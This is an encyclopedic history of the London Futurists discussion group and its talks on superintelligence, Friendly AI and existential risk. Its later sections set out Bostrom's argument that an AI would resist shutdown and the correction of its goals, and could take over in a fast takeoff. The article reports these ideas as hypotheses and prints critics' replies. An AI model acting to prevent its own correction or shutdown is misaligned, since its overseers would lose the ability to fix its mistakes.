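# London Futurists events on artificial intelligence, the Singularity and existential risk

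## What London Futurists is and how its events work

London Futurists is a volunteer-run discussion group that holds public talks, webinars and pub evenings about how technology may change human life. David Wood, a former smartphone executive, chairs it and has organised most of its events since 2008. Its stated mission is "serious analysis of radical scenarios for the disruptions ahead". The group has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since its first year.

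A few terms come up often at these events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

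The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people change the world too fast or too deeply to foresee. The word has several senses, and a meeting that Wood led in September 2008 opened with the question of how they relate. UKTA's *Nine key questions about the coming Technological Singularity* (2008), the notice for the meeting, quoted the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge expected the human era to end soon after.

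London Futurists came out of the transhumanist movement, which holds that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Scholars disagree about how new transhumanism is. According to the Encyclopedia of Anthropology, some analysts see it as "humanism on steroids", while transhumanists tend to say that it both inherits the Enlightenment and breaks radically with human history.

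### From ExtroBritannia to London Futurists

The UK Transhumanist Association (UKTA) began in about 2004, as a co-founder recalled when writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in December 2014. An organiser who used the name Estropico ran its monthly public event, ExtroBritannia. These meetings may be slightly older than the association, since Wood (2015) traces them back to at least 2003 in *100 not out*, a short history of his own series.

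Wood counts his own series from 15 March 2008. The original notice for that afternoon, *ExtroBritannia's March event. Transhumanism in the UK, 2008-2012* (estropico, 2008), announced the next ExtroBritannia meeting, with nothing to suggest a new group. Three people were to give fifteen-minute talks on how British attitudes to transhumanism might change by 2012. They were Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ben Zaiboc and David Wood, both listed as "UKTA, London".

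Some accounts put the start in February 2008 instead, with a Facebook group. Both dates may be right, because Wood says he publicised the early meetings through a Facebook group called UK Humanity+, which could have opened a few weeks before the first meeting. March is the better documented date and the one Wood uses. In 2009 he discovered Meetup, a website for organising local groups, and from then on he used the name "London Futurists".

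The early meetings are part of the history of both the UK Transhumanist Association and London Futurists. The Lecture List's *UK Transhumanist Association*, a page on a public listings site, has eighteen entries between March 2008 and June 2010, all within the series that Wood claims as the first years of London Futurists. One is the October 2009 talk on machine superintelligence by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. That talk should be credited to both groups, since the same person ran the series for both.

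The overlap continued after the change of name. The UKTA became Humanity+ UK (UKH+), which held a conference at Conway Hall in April 2010. *Report from Humanity+ UK 2010* (2010), written by an attendee, thanks Wood for organising it. When a free day of talks was held at Birkbeck College in October 2011, Humanity+ UK (2011) published the programme on its own website, while the announcement appeared on the London Futurists Meetup page. The speakers, the college and the subjects carried over too, but the invitation to newcomers changed. ExtroBritannia meetings were the public events of a transhumanist association, whereas London Futurists tells prospective members that they need not be a "Techno Geek" and asks whether talk of "Humanity+" might be hype.

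Wood came from the mobile phone business. He spent ten years at Psion, which made handheld computers, ten at Symbian, the smartphone software company he co-founded in 1998, and then three at the consultancy Accenture, according to a profile in CXM (2020). By 2012, half a billion phones carried software that his teams had written. He has a Cambridge degree in mathematics and did doctoral research there in the philosophy of science, but he is not an AI researcher. His role at the events has been to find speakers, chair the discussion and write about it afterwards. The group depends heavily on him, and it held fewer meetings when Accenture took up more of his attention in 2011 and 2012.

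### An afternoon at Birkbeck

For most of its history, London Futurists held its events on Saturday afternoons in a lecture room at Birkbeck, a University of London college in Bloomsbury.

A London Futurists event starts with a speaker, and often with a book. In September 2016 Wood hosted the Swiss futurist Gerd Leonhard to coincide with the publication of Leonhard's *Technology vs. Humanity*. The host doesn't have to agree with the guest. In *Two cheers for "Technology vs. Humanity"*, Wood (2016) said he had mixed feelings about the book's emphasis on a clash between man and machine, which he thought was only one of several possible futures. Members can also suggest subjects.

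Wood then posts a detailed announcement online, with a summary of the argument and a biography of the speaker. For many of the older events, these announcements are the main record, so it is hard to know what the speaker actually said.

The 2008 meetings ran from two until four. They were free at first, but by 2015 Wood was charging £5 to cover room hire. Wood most values the questions after the talk, and he gives the regulars much of the credit for the success of the series because they "reliably ask speakers a probing and illuminating set of questions". At some physical meetings he used Slido or Glisser, which let people submit questions from their phones and vote on which the speaker should take.

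Afterwards, those who can stay go to the pub. The March 2008 notice also invited people to join the regulars beforehand, from half past twelve, at the Friend at Hand behind Russell Square station. By that autumn the lunch had moved to the Marlborough Arms in Torrington Place (estropico, 2008), which became the group's usual pub. The pub was probably the easiest place for a first-time visitor to get to know the group, since they could talk to the regulars informally.

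Wood began filming events and posting the videos online some time before 2015. The archive on the group's website is organised by year and starts in 2014, so the 2009 and 2010 talks on superintelligence predate it.

### Going online

By 2015, well before he had to move events online, Wood had added occasional sessions on Google Hangouts on Air, which broadcast group video calls live. He switched to Zoom in 2019, when Google reorganised its products.

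London Futurists had planned a meeting at Birkbeck for 2 p.m. on Saturday 14 March 2020. As Covid-19 spread, the group postponed the meeting, refunded the tickets and held a free Zoom discussion at the same hour, titled *What lessons should futurists highlight from the Covid-19 crisis?* (2020). Five panellists each spoke for five to ten minutes before the discussion opened up. Between 50 and 60 people stayed logged in throughout. Some spoke, and more typed in the text chat.

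Five days later, Wood (2020) described what had gone wrong in *Improving online events, for the sake of a better discussion*. Zoom switched the picture to whoever made a noise, so a cough could put a silent participant on screen for five seconds. He edited these moments out of the recording. Deciding who should speak next was a more serious problem. A chair can look for good points in the text chat, but they scroll away in a busy meeting. Wood wanted people to vote on which question to discuss next, but his version of Zoom had no such feature. A reader pointed him to a paid add-on the next day. On 7 April, London Futurists (2020) tried a different platform, Crowdcast, for a webinar about books on existential risk, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Attendees could vote on each other's questions, and the moderator could bring attendees on screen to join the discussion. The webinars have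 included voting since then.

After the move, neither speakers nor audience had to be in London. A 2026 webinar on the ethics of transhumanism paired a philosopher from Villanova University in Pennsylvania with an ethicist from Queen's University in Canada. Webinars were free to attend, and some took place on weekday evenings. They were also cheaper to put on than in-person events, and for a time Wood scheduled one almost every week, a pace he later said he did not expect to resume.

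One recipient of the group's newsletter objected to the new direction in March 2020, replying that the response to the pandemic contained no futurism and that "Reactionism" might be a better name. Wood first wanted to defend the group's record of thinking ahead. On reflection, he asked instead whether society had heard futurists' warnings that it was unprepared for major risks, and answered "not really".

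### Pubs, swarms and a podcast

In-person meetings later resumed alongside the webinars. In April 2023, London Futurists (2023) paired an afternoon talk at Birkbeck, "The case for Singularity Activism", with an open discussion at the Marlborough Arms. Since then, it has also held events entirely in pubs. At Ye Olde Cock Tavern in Fleet Street, people eat from 6pm and talk from 6:45pm to 8:30pm. The organisers limit the room to 35 or 45 people, depending on the event.

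The conversation is more structured than the setting implies. Before an evening on geopolitics in April 2025, Wood sent everyone a list of questions, beginning with whether new AI capabilities might upend the existing order or whether people overstate AI's potential. He also asked each person to prepare one possible surprise to share as an ice-breaker. Wood spent the evening in a hospital emergency department, and two other members of the circle, Rohit Talwar and Tony Czarnecki, chaired in his place (Wood, 2025, *Technology and the future of geopolitics*).

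London Futurists uses the name "swarm" for an open online group conversation, like one around a pub table, as opposed to a webinar with speakers and an audience. The group ran its swarms midweek on the chat platform Discord, including one in early 2026 on how to communicate the risks of AI. By February 2026 it was trying out a replacement, a Zoom meeting without registration where people could turn on their cameras and exchange comments in the chat.

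Wood also presents the London Futurists Podcast with Calum Chace, a former business executive who has written books on superintelligence and the future of jobs. London Futurists had released 132 episodes by July 2026. In the first, the hosts said they were excited but realistic about technology, and discussed why new technology often arrives late. Later episodes are mostly interviews. They reach people who wouldn't spend a Saturday afternoon at a meeting, but they lack the open discussion that Wood thinks makes the meetings work.

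### How many people take part

Two sets of numbers describe the size of London Futurists, and they are very far apart.

A biography of Wood from around 2015, femtech.health's *David Wood*, gives London Futurists more than 3,000 members. IMDb's undated *David Wood* gives more than 7,000, and by May 2020 the figure in CXM was over 8,000. The most recent figure, over 9,000, is in Infoshare's *David Wood*, a speaker page for a technology conference in Poland. The page also claims that this makes London Futurists the world's largest meetup focused on foresight, but no comparison with other groups supports the claim. Figures in speaker biographies presumably come from the speaker.

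Even if the totals are exact, they count people who once joined a free online group. Joining carries no obligation, and someone who loses interest or leaves London can stay on the list for years. The organiser of another discussion group wrote on Meetup that they had joined London Futurists because of a holiday in the city and were still receiving its announcements years later. The first lockdown event, held when much of the country was about to be stuck at home, drew 50 to 60 people, less than one per cent of the stated membership.

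The number of events is more certain. Wood counted 10 in 2008, 13 in 2009 and 11 in 2010, then 21 in each of 2013 and 2014. The Meetup page showed 342 past events in February 2026 and 346 by mid-April. Sign-ups for single events that spring were modest. Czarnecki's online conversation about avoiding a "Bad Future" and a pub evening on longevity research each had 21. The transhumanism webinar had 45 shortly before it took place, up from 32 earlier.

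Sign-ups are an imperfect guide too, because people can sign up and not attend, or attend without signing up that way. In April 2026 London Futurists had 25 sign-ups for a free two-day conference it was planning with the IEET for September, before formal registration opened. The conference brought together 140 people, according to James Hughes, who spoke there for the co-hosts (Hughes 2026, *IEET News*). Neither count includes people who only watch the recordings or listen to the podcast. A fair estimate for an ordinary event is a few dozen people, with occasional larger gatherings. This figure is more relevant than the 9,000 for judging how many Londoners heard a given argument about AI in the room.

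Not all of those people came for AI. In the first months of 2026, the programme included a webinar on why foresight reports so rarely improve anything, the pub evening on arguments against funding longevity science, and the webinar on transhumanist ethics. Of the twenty themes that the organisers proposed for the September conference, two mentioned AI by name, one of them "AI misalignment: how bad could things get?" The others included post-capitalism, human enhancement and a possible new cold war. The podcast is similarly varied. London Futurists' episode list has an interview with Nate Soares, a prominent voice on the dangers of superintelligence, a few places away from episodes on hydrogen cars and cold fusion.

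This mix of topics dates back to at least 2008. Of the eighteen UKTA entries between March 2008 and June 2010, roughly five had titles about AI, brain emulation or the Singularity. Much of the rest covered cryonics, nanofactories, energy and the prospect of a 10,000-year lifespan.

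## Shane Legg's 2009 forecast and the debate on Friendly AI

Wood led a discussion of the Singularity at Birkbeck on 20 September 2008. UKTA had published its agenda of nine questions in advance. The first was about definitions. The next three were whether any argument rules out a Singularity in principle, what people should learn from "the embarrassing history of AI", and whether a Singularity was plausible within about fifty years. Three more concerned bottlenecks, the likeliest timescale and the biggest uncertainties. The other two were the practical questions of whether people should do everything in their power to prevent a Singularity and whether they could make a good outcome more likely. The notice gives only the questions, so the group's answers are unknown.

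A year later Shane Legg came to Birkbeck with answers to several of them, including a rough date.

### Legg's talk

Legg spoke on "Machine Super Intelligence" to an audience of 50 on the afternoon of 31 October 2009. Wood chaired the talk, and estropico had advertised it on the extropy-chat mailing list (estropico 2009, *ExtroBritannia*).

Legg was then a postdoctoral researcher at University College London (UCL)'s Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. He came from New Zealand, had trained in mathematics, and had worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to academia in 2003. In the talk's announcement, *Machine super intelligence*, Wood (2009) adds that Legg received his PhD in Switzerland in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, who devised a mathematical model of ideal intelligence called AIXI.

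Legg met Demis Hassabis, another researcher at UCL, in 2009, according to TIME, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg later said in *From academia to industry* that the founders wanted to combine machine learning with systems neuroscience to build agents with general intelligence. His Birkbeck talk drew on both fields, so he was already thinking along these lines. There is no evidence that the Birkbeck meeting had anything to do with the company.

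### A program that learned several games

The first thirty or so slides, which took about 100 minutes including questions, were on the theory of machine intelligence and on programs that apply it. AIXI is a definition of a perfect agent, one that acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. Before each action it considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far. It gives each environment a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple explanations count for more. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

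MC-AIXI is an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) explains its two shortcuts. The program considers only environments that it can describe with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits (up to 96 in the tests). It also samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures instead of working through them all.

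By the time of the talk, MC-AIXI could learn simple prediction problems, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, mazes where it saw only its surroundings, a simple form of Pac-Man and several "Tiger" games. In a Tiger game, the player must choose between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger, and can accept a small penalty to listen first. Draughts was next, and then chess. Wood was impressed that the program had no built-in knowledge of good play and learned to play well from experience.

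These achievements were modest. MC-AIXI needed about 500,000 steps of experience to play noughts and crosses nearly perfectly against an opponent that moved at random. It had to learn from penalties that it couldn't play on a filled square. Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, took five million steps. In Pac-Man the program learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Still, MC-AIXI matched or beat two rival learning programs on all the smaller games, and it was a real advance for one program to learn so many different games. The mathematical case for its good long-run performance applies only where the agent can recover from any mistake, and people who worry about superintelligence doubt that the real world is like that.

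### The Halloween Scenario

The last of Legg's 43 slides was "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". The account here follows Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, written two days after the talk. The slide made three assumptions, drew two conclusions from them and ended with a problem:

1. Desktop computers with a petaflop of computing power are widely available.
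2. AI researchers have powerful algorithms that "explain and replicate deep belief networks".
3. Scientists understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.
4. Many research groups are therefore working on brain-like AGI.
5. Some of them get promising results, and with these they win access to exaflop supercomputers.
6. There is still "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

A petaflop is a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) arithmetic operations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand times more. Deep belief networks were a leading kind of neural network in 2009. They consist of layers of simple units, and each layer learns to model the patterns in the layer below. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment.

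The danger comes when a group moves a nearly human-level program from a petaflop computer to an exaflop one. Wood thought a superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with completely unpredictable results.

Friendly AI was an early name for the project of designing AI that stays safe for humans however intelligent it becomes. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had set out the idea at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The project is difficult partly because an AI may rewrite itself. The institute compared this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. An AI with good goals should likewise refuse to change them, but only if it can correctly predict the effect of each change. MIRI's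 *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical series of a million changes to an AI's code, none of which could contain a catastrophic error.

### How the scenario held up

Legg got the desktop computers only partly right. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* at the end of 2009, Legg (2009) estimated that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10<sup>13</sup> single-precision (32-bit) operations a second, a hundredth of a petaflop. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top desktop card released in 2022, reaches about 83 trillion operations a second at that precision, or a twelfth of a petaflop. It passes a petaflop only with 8-bit numbers and a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. AI programs often run well on 8-bit numbers, so the shortfall matters less than it seems. Legg also expected a supercomputer to reach an exaflop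 by 2020 on a standard test that uses 64-bit numbers. The American machine Frontier reached that speed in 2022.

The assumption about algorithms was wrong in its details. Wood cited MC-AIXI as an example of the progress behind it, but MC-AIXI contains no deep belief network, so its success at games was weak evidence for the assumption. Researchers largely dropped deep belief networks in the early 2010s, once they could train many-layered networks directly. Large language models, which became the main route towards AGI, learn by predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words. In *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book about DeepMind, Mallaby quotes a speaker who had expected the result to be "pathetic". Legg's broader guess in his blog post was better. He thought layered networks might do the work of the brain's cortex in an AGI before neuroscientists understood the cortex.

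The prediction about reinforcement learning in the brain is harder to judge. Legg had asked researchers whether they would understand this process before 2020, and they typically replied that they already had a decent outline. That outline has held up, but neuroscientists still argue over which learning rule the brain uses. AI developers have gone ahead without an answer, training language models with reinforcement learning methods that come mostly from computer science.

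Many groups are now trying to build AGI, as Legg expected, though their systems are only loosely brain-like. The leading companies didn't need donated supercomputer time, because investors paid for their own clusters, which exceed an exaflop at the lower precision used for training. Abilities have grown very fast, but over a succession of models rather than in the sudden jump Wood described.

Legg was right about the missing theory of Friendly AI. Developers train their models to behave well and test them before release, but they have no theory that guarantees safety at any level of intelligence. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June that Hassabis saw AGI arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He feared a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and wanted regulation that could keep up. He would have less to fear if the laboratories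 could show that their systems were safe. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety.

Unlike the slide, which described one possible future, Legg's blog post gave probabilities. His most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. One reader, Carl Shulman, asked how he could be so sure when other well-informed people disagreed, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He said that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave similar dates, but admitted that he might have asked an unrepresentative group. That is a serious weakness in a forecast with such a narrow range. In a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he still expected AGI around 2028.

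### The argument on Wood's blog

Wood considered two ways to respond to the scenario. One was to shift research away from other kinds of AGI and into Friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard because so many groups work independently around the world. The other was to look for reasons why AGI might take longer. Wood called this "reckless" given the progress Legg had described.

His readers were less sure. Dirk Bruere suspected that nobody could make AI friendly until they understood AGI. By then, he thought, it might be too late, unless people could somehow restrict the AGI to creating Friendly AI. But anyone who could reliably restrict an AGI to that task would already have solved much of the problem.

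A reader called Richie thought the danger might be only a "thin possibility". In his experience, more intelligent people were usually better people, and those who did terrible things were exceptions. He thought a superintelligent machine would probably see humans as its stupid parents and have trouble justifying killing them. It might leave home out of embarrassment, or switch itself off because talking to people was like talking to ants. He also thought such machines were a long way off, since nobody had built anything as complex as a mouse. Evolution had taken four billion years to get from simple cells to computers, and human-level intelligence might need 10,000 exaflop machines.

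In *The need for Friendly AI*, Wood (2009) answered him point by point on 5 November. He wrote that everyone knows people who are clever but not wise, and that Friendly AI was meant to supply what such people lack. A machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, he argued, because it could conclude that the planet would be better off with far fewer humans. He thought even a slim possibility was worth worrying about because the whole human race was at stake.

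Richie's argument about goodness relies on a single species. Humans evolved to live together and depend on one another, and a machine need not share that history. Another reader, Brandon Thomson, pointed him to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that a superintelligence with almost any final goal would seek more resources, including those that people need to live.

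But Wood was generalising from people too. His clever but unwise acquaintances are enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but they provide little evidence of how often intelligent machines would lack goodness. Wood also assumed that a single mistake could be catastrophic, which is true only if one system can gain enough power to do that much harm. Without an estimate of how thin the possibility is, the "thin possibility" argument would apply equally to any imaginable disaster. It also doesn't show that research on Friendly AI would reduce the risk.

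Wood discussed timing using a slide from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute researcher most closely associated with Friendly AI. It showed the range of human ability as a small part of a much longer scale, so a machine might take years to reach the bottom of that range and then pass through it very quickly. Wood also guessed that better algorithms could matter more than faster hardware, pointing out that an ant, with its tiny brain, moves in ways that no robot of the time could match.

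Richie was right that AGI would not arrive within the ten years he mentioned, and that the hardware would matter a great deal. Language models needed enormous computing power as well as new algorithms. His comparison with evolution was weaker, since engineers, unlike evolution, can work towards a goal. He also asked whether a computer that could learn could ever create. Wood replied that computers had already helped to write music and prove theorems. Computers now do both far better than they did in 2009. Yudkowsky's single scale has turned out to be too simple, since AI systems passed people at some tasks years before they could manage others that most people find easy.

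The talk attracted some attention outside London. The American blog Accelerating Future recommended it within days, and contrasted it with a sceptical article about unfriendly AI that the managing director of the IEET had published the same day. The blog's readers already followed the subject, so this is better evidence of interest among transhumanists than among the general public.

### Roko Mijic and the case for hybrid AI

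Wood ended his report on Legg's talk by asking for someone to speak about Friendly AI. Roko Mijic spoke on the subject at Birkbeck on 23 January 2010. Mijic had studied mathematics at Cambridge and informatics at Edinburgh, and was an adviser to the Singularity Institute. The UK Transhumanist Association (2010) said he would argue that human-level AI could lead to disaster in many ways, and then offer ideas for making a superintelligence benevolent. *Can we make sure the superintelligent machines are friendly?*, by Anissimov and Mijic, had already appeared in the American magazine GOOD that winter.

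Wood described part of the talk a week later. Mijic used the example of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, in which an alien race, the Krell, build a machine that turns their thoughts into reality. The machine also gives power to their unconscious hatreds, and they die in a single night. Mijic also argued that people would struggle to agree on which values to give an AI, because they have disagreed about values throughout history.

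Wood (2010), in *In praise of hybrid AI*, considered the possible responses. He rejected denial, arguing that even a 1 per cent chance of human-level AI within twenty years deserved serious study. A worldwide ban on AI research would be hard to police, because nobody could say where safe computer science ended. Yudkowsky had proposed building an AI to work out what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought faster, but critics doubted that everyone's wishes would converge. A fourth option was to copy a human brain in software. Researchers at a workshop in October 2009 had largely agreed that this was more likely to turn out well than designing an AGI from scratch. Wood worried that even a kind person's brain might contain "secret devils" like those of the Krell.

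He preferred hybrid intelligence, in which people become smarter through ever closer links with computers. His best evidence was an account by the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov of a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at directing their machines.

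Wood's objection to copying brains applies at least as strongly to his own proposal. The Krell machine was a hybrid that amplified living minds, and it destroyed them. Wood warned in the same post that people would think too slowly to check the reasoning of advanced computers, and closer links between the two might not solve that problem. The chess result depended on the humans still having something to add, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can rarely improve on their moves.

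## How Bostrom's arguments reached the group's audiences, and who disputed them

Three months after Mijic's talk at Birkbeck, the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on "Reducing Existential Risks" at Conway Hall in central London. Bostrom was the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In 1998 he and David Pearce, an independent researcher based in Brighton, had set up the World Transhumanist Association, so many in the audience probably knew of Bostrom.

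Humanity+ UK 2010 was a one-day conference on 24 April. Wood, who had helped arrange the speakers, published the agenda in *Registration is open* (2010). Bostrom had a forty-minute slot, the last before the closing panel.

Nearly 200 people attended, about four times as many as had heard Legg the previous autumn. In *Practical magic*, Wood (2010) wrote that Bostrom told them there were more scholarly papers on dung beetle reproduction than on the possibility of human extinction. Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, remembered the comparison slightly differently. Blogging as Anders3 (2010), he wrote in *A sense of proportion* that the two literatures were about the same size. Sandberg's version may be more reliable, because Wood admitted that he had been too busy running the event to concentrate on the talks for long. Either way, few researchers were working on extinction, though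 more research wouldn't necessarily make it less likely.

*Report from Humanity+ UK 2010*, written by an attendee, notes that many speakers made predictions but only Bostrom gave probabilities. Max More, another philosopher of transhumanism, opened the day with "Singularity Skepticism" and had as much time as Bostrom. Sandberg understood More's main complaint to be that most Singularity scenarios ignore how complicated real societies and economies are.

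Wood heard some "mild-mannered grumbles" afterwards that there was too little time for questions, that some talks were too academic or assumed too much background, and that more journalists should have been there. He concluded that the movement needed to get better at marketing, by which he meant choosing a few messages, finding out how outsiders heard them and "listening more than talking".

### A hundred million lives

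Bostrom's case for prioritizing extinction risk is partly arithmetic. The best-known version comes from a paper he published in 2013, and there is no evidence that the Conway Hall audience heard the paper's figures.

Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Extinction would prevent all of them. Now suppose that a project lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in a hundred million. The expected gain is

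10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives,

or a hundred million. Bostrom considers this conservative, because it leaves out people living in space and minds that run on computers.

The calculation depends on counting future lives as much as present ones, and on trusting expected values when the probabilities are tiny. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes Bostrom's passage and argues that such estimates are also inflated. One reason is that the 10<sup>16</sup> figure assumes that people who escape one catastrophe will survive everything else for a billion years. If humanity instead faces a one in a thousand risk of extinction every century, it will last about another thousand centuries on average, which gives 10<sup>12</sup> lives. The same small cut in this century's risk would then save about 10,000 lives in expectation.

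Saving 10,000 lives would still be an excellent result for a cheap project, but the number is no longer large enough to outweigh every other use of the money. No one can measure a change of one in a hundred million, so it would be hard to show that a given project had lowered the risk at all. The arithmetic also covers every kind of extinction, so Bostrom needed a different argument to put AI near the top of the list.

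### Sandberg, Barrat and Tallinn

Bostrom did not speak at the next Humanity+ UK conference, in 2011, which the organisers also advertised on the London Futurists Meetup page. Sandberg gave a talk there on the future of ideas about machine intelligence. From then on, other people brought Bostrom's arguments to the group.

Sandberg returned on 27 April 2013 to speak at Birkbeck on how to assess major risks. The notice, London Futurists' *Assessing major risks*, listed "super-AI" with nuclear war, pandemics, runaway climate change and comet impacts. Sandberg planned to discuss how to judge a danger with little or no history, how to present the uncertainty to the public and which biases distort the message. These problems are especially serious for AI. Astronomers can estimate the rate of large impacts from craters, but superintelligence has no comparable record. The estimate may also be wrong.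 If experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that their reasoning contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake matters far more than their estimate.

An event nine months later was about AI alone. London Futurists scheduled a free online panel about James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* for the evening of Sunday 26 January 2014, using Hangouts on Air. Barrat, a documentary film-maker, had become interested in AI in 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks were relaxed about sharing the planet with intelligent machines, but Clarke thought the machines would probably come to dominate.

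The other announced panellists were the novelists William Hertling and Calum Chace; Peter Rothman, the editor of *H+ Magazine*; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Tallinn had already endorsed the book, writing, "I wish it was science fiction but I know it's not." He later took part in other London Futurists panels on what to do about the problem.

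Barrat's central claim is that advanced machines will neither love nor hate people, and could destroy them through indifference. This is close to Bostrom's view, but the notice for the panel also included the claim that such machines would have "survival drives much like our own". Bostrom (2012) had already objected to the word "drive" in this context. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he pointed out that people don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. A machine might resist being switched off for the same kind of reason, without any fear of death. The difference matters in a debate with sceptics, who can fairly reply to the claim about survival drives that nobody has to give a machine human instincts.

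In July 2014 Wood planned a talk on Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, called "Superintelligence – how afraid should we be?" He intended to assess Bostrom's analysis and add material from Barrat. The talk was for the Computational Intelligence Unconference at the BT Centre, a meeting with a programme largely supplied by the people attending. London Futurists did not organise the event but was "pleased to support" it, according to the group's *The future of intelligence* (2014). Wood's answer to the question in his title does not seem to have survived.

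### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom begins by separating intelligence from goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His "orthogonality thesis", set out in the 2012 paper, is that almost any level of this skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular beach.

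This was a more careful answer to Richie, the reader of Wood's blog who had expected a superintelligence to be good. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine could be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty is needed to understand them. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and leaves open how likely engineers are to build a machine with bad goals.

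The next step is the "instrumental convergence thesis". Some things are useful for almost any goal, so a wide range of intelligent machines would probably seek them. A machine with a goal for next year is more likely to achieve it if the machine still exists then, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It is also more likely to succeed if it still has the same goal, so it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, adds resources, better technology and greater intelligence to the list. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a machine that might change its own goals to convince others that it will keep its side of a bargain.

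If both claims are true, a small mistake in a machine's goals is dangerous, because the machine would have reasons to take what people need and to prevent them from correcting the mistake. Brundage quotes Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, who imagined that an AI instructed to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

People normally correct mistakes by trying again. The last part of the argument is that they might not be able to, because a machine could improve too quickly. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

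rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how skilful that effort is. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human developers supply the effort. After a "crossover point", most of it comes from the system itself, so a more intelligent system improves itself faster. If recalcitrance stays the same while the effort grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.

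In a fast takeoff, one project might get so far ahead that its machine could impose its goals on the whole world. The interviewer in *Letter from Utopia*, a conversation with Bostrom about the book, said people must manage this situation on "our first and only try". Bostrom accepted that a slow takeoff was possible, but thought a fast or moderate one deserved serious attention.

Brundage collected several objections to this part, mostly about how the ratio behaves. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental tools, with no single place to improve them all, so one project would struggle to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between effort and progress in other technologies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suspected that AI research might run into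 a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, though his change of mind about the danger does not settle whether research will hit that wall.

These are good objections to the idea of a sudden takeover by one machine, but they weaken the earlier steps of the argument much less. If progress is gradual and several companies share it, people will have more chances to notice a system with bad goals, but they will still have to notice it and agree to act.

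### Hearing Bostrom in person

There is no known record of Bostrom speaking at an event under the London Futurists name. The 2010 conference was a Humanity+ UK event. He was not a guest on any of the thirty podcast episodes that London Futurists released between June 2024 and May 2025. Guests on those episodes included Max More, Katja Grace and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who discussed human extinction. Records of the older meetings are incomplete, so Bostrom may have spoken at one.

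Bostrom presented *Superintelligence* at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) on 3 July 2014, according to a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, which directed readers to a waiting list. Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, chaired the event. Its theme was that people have one advantage over a future superintelligence, which is that "we get to make the first move". Londoners could also hear Wood's opinion of the book at the unconference.

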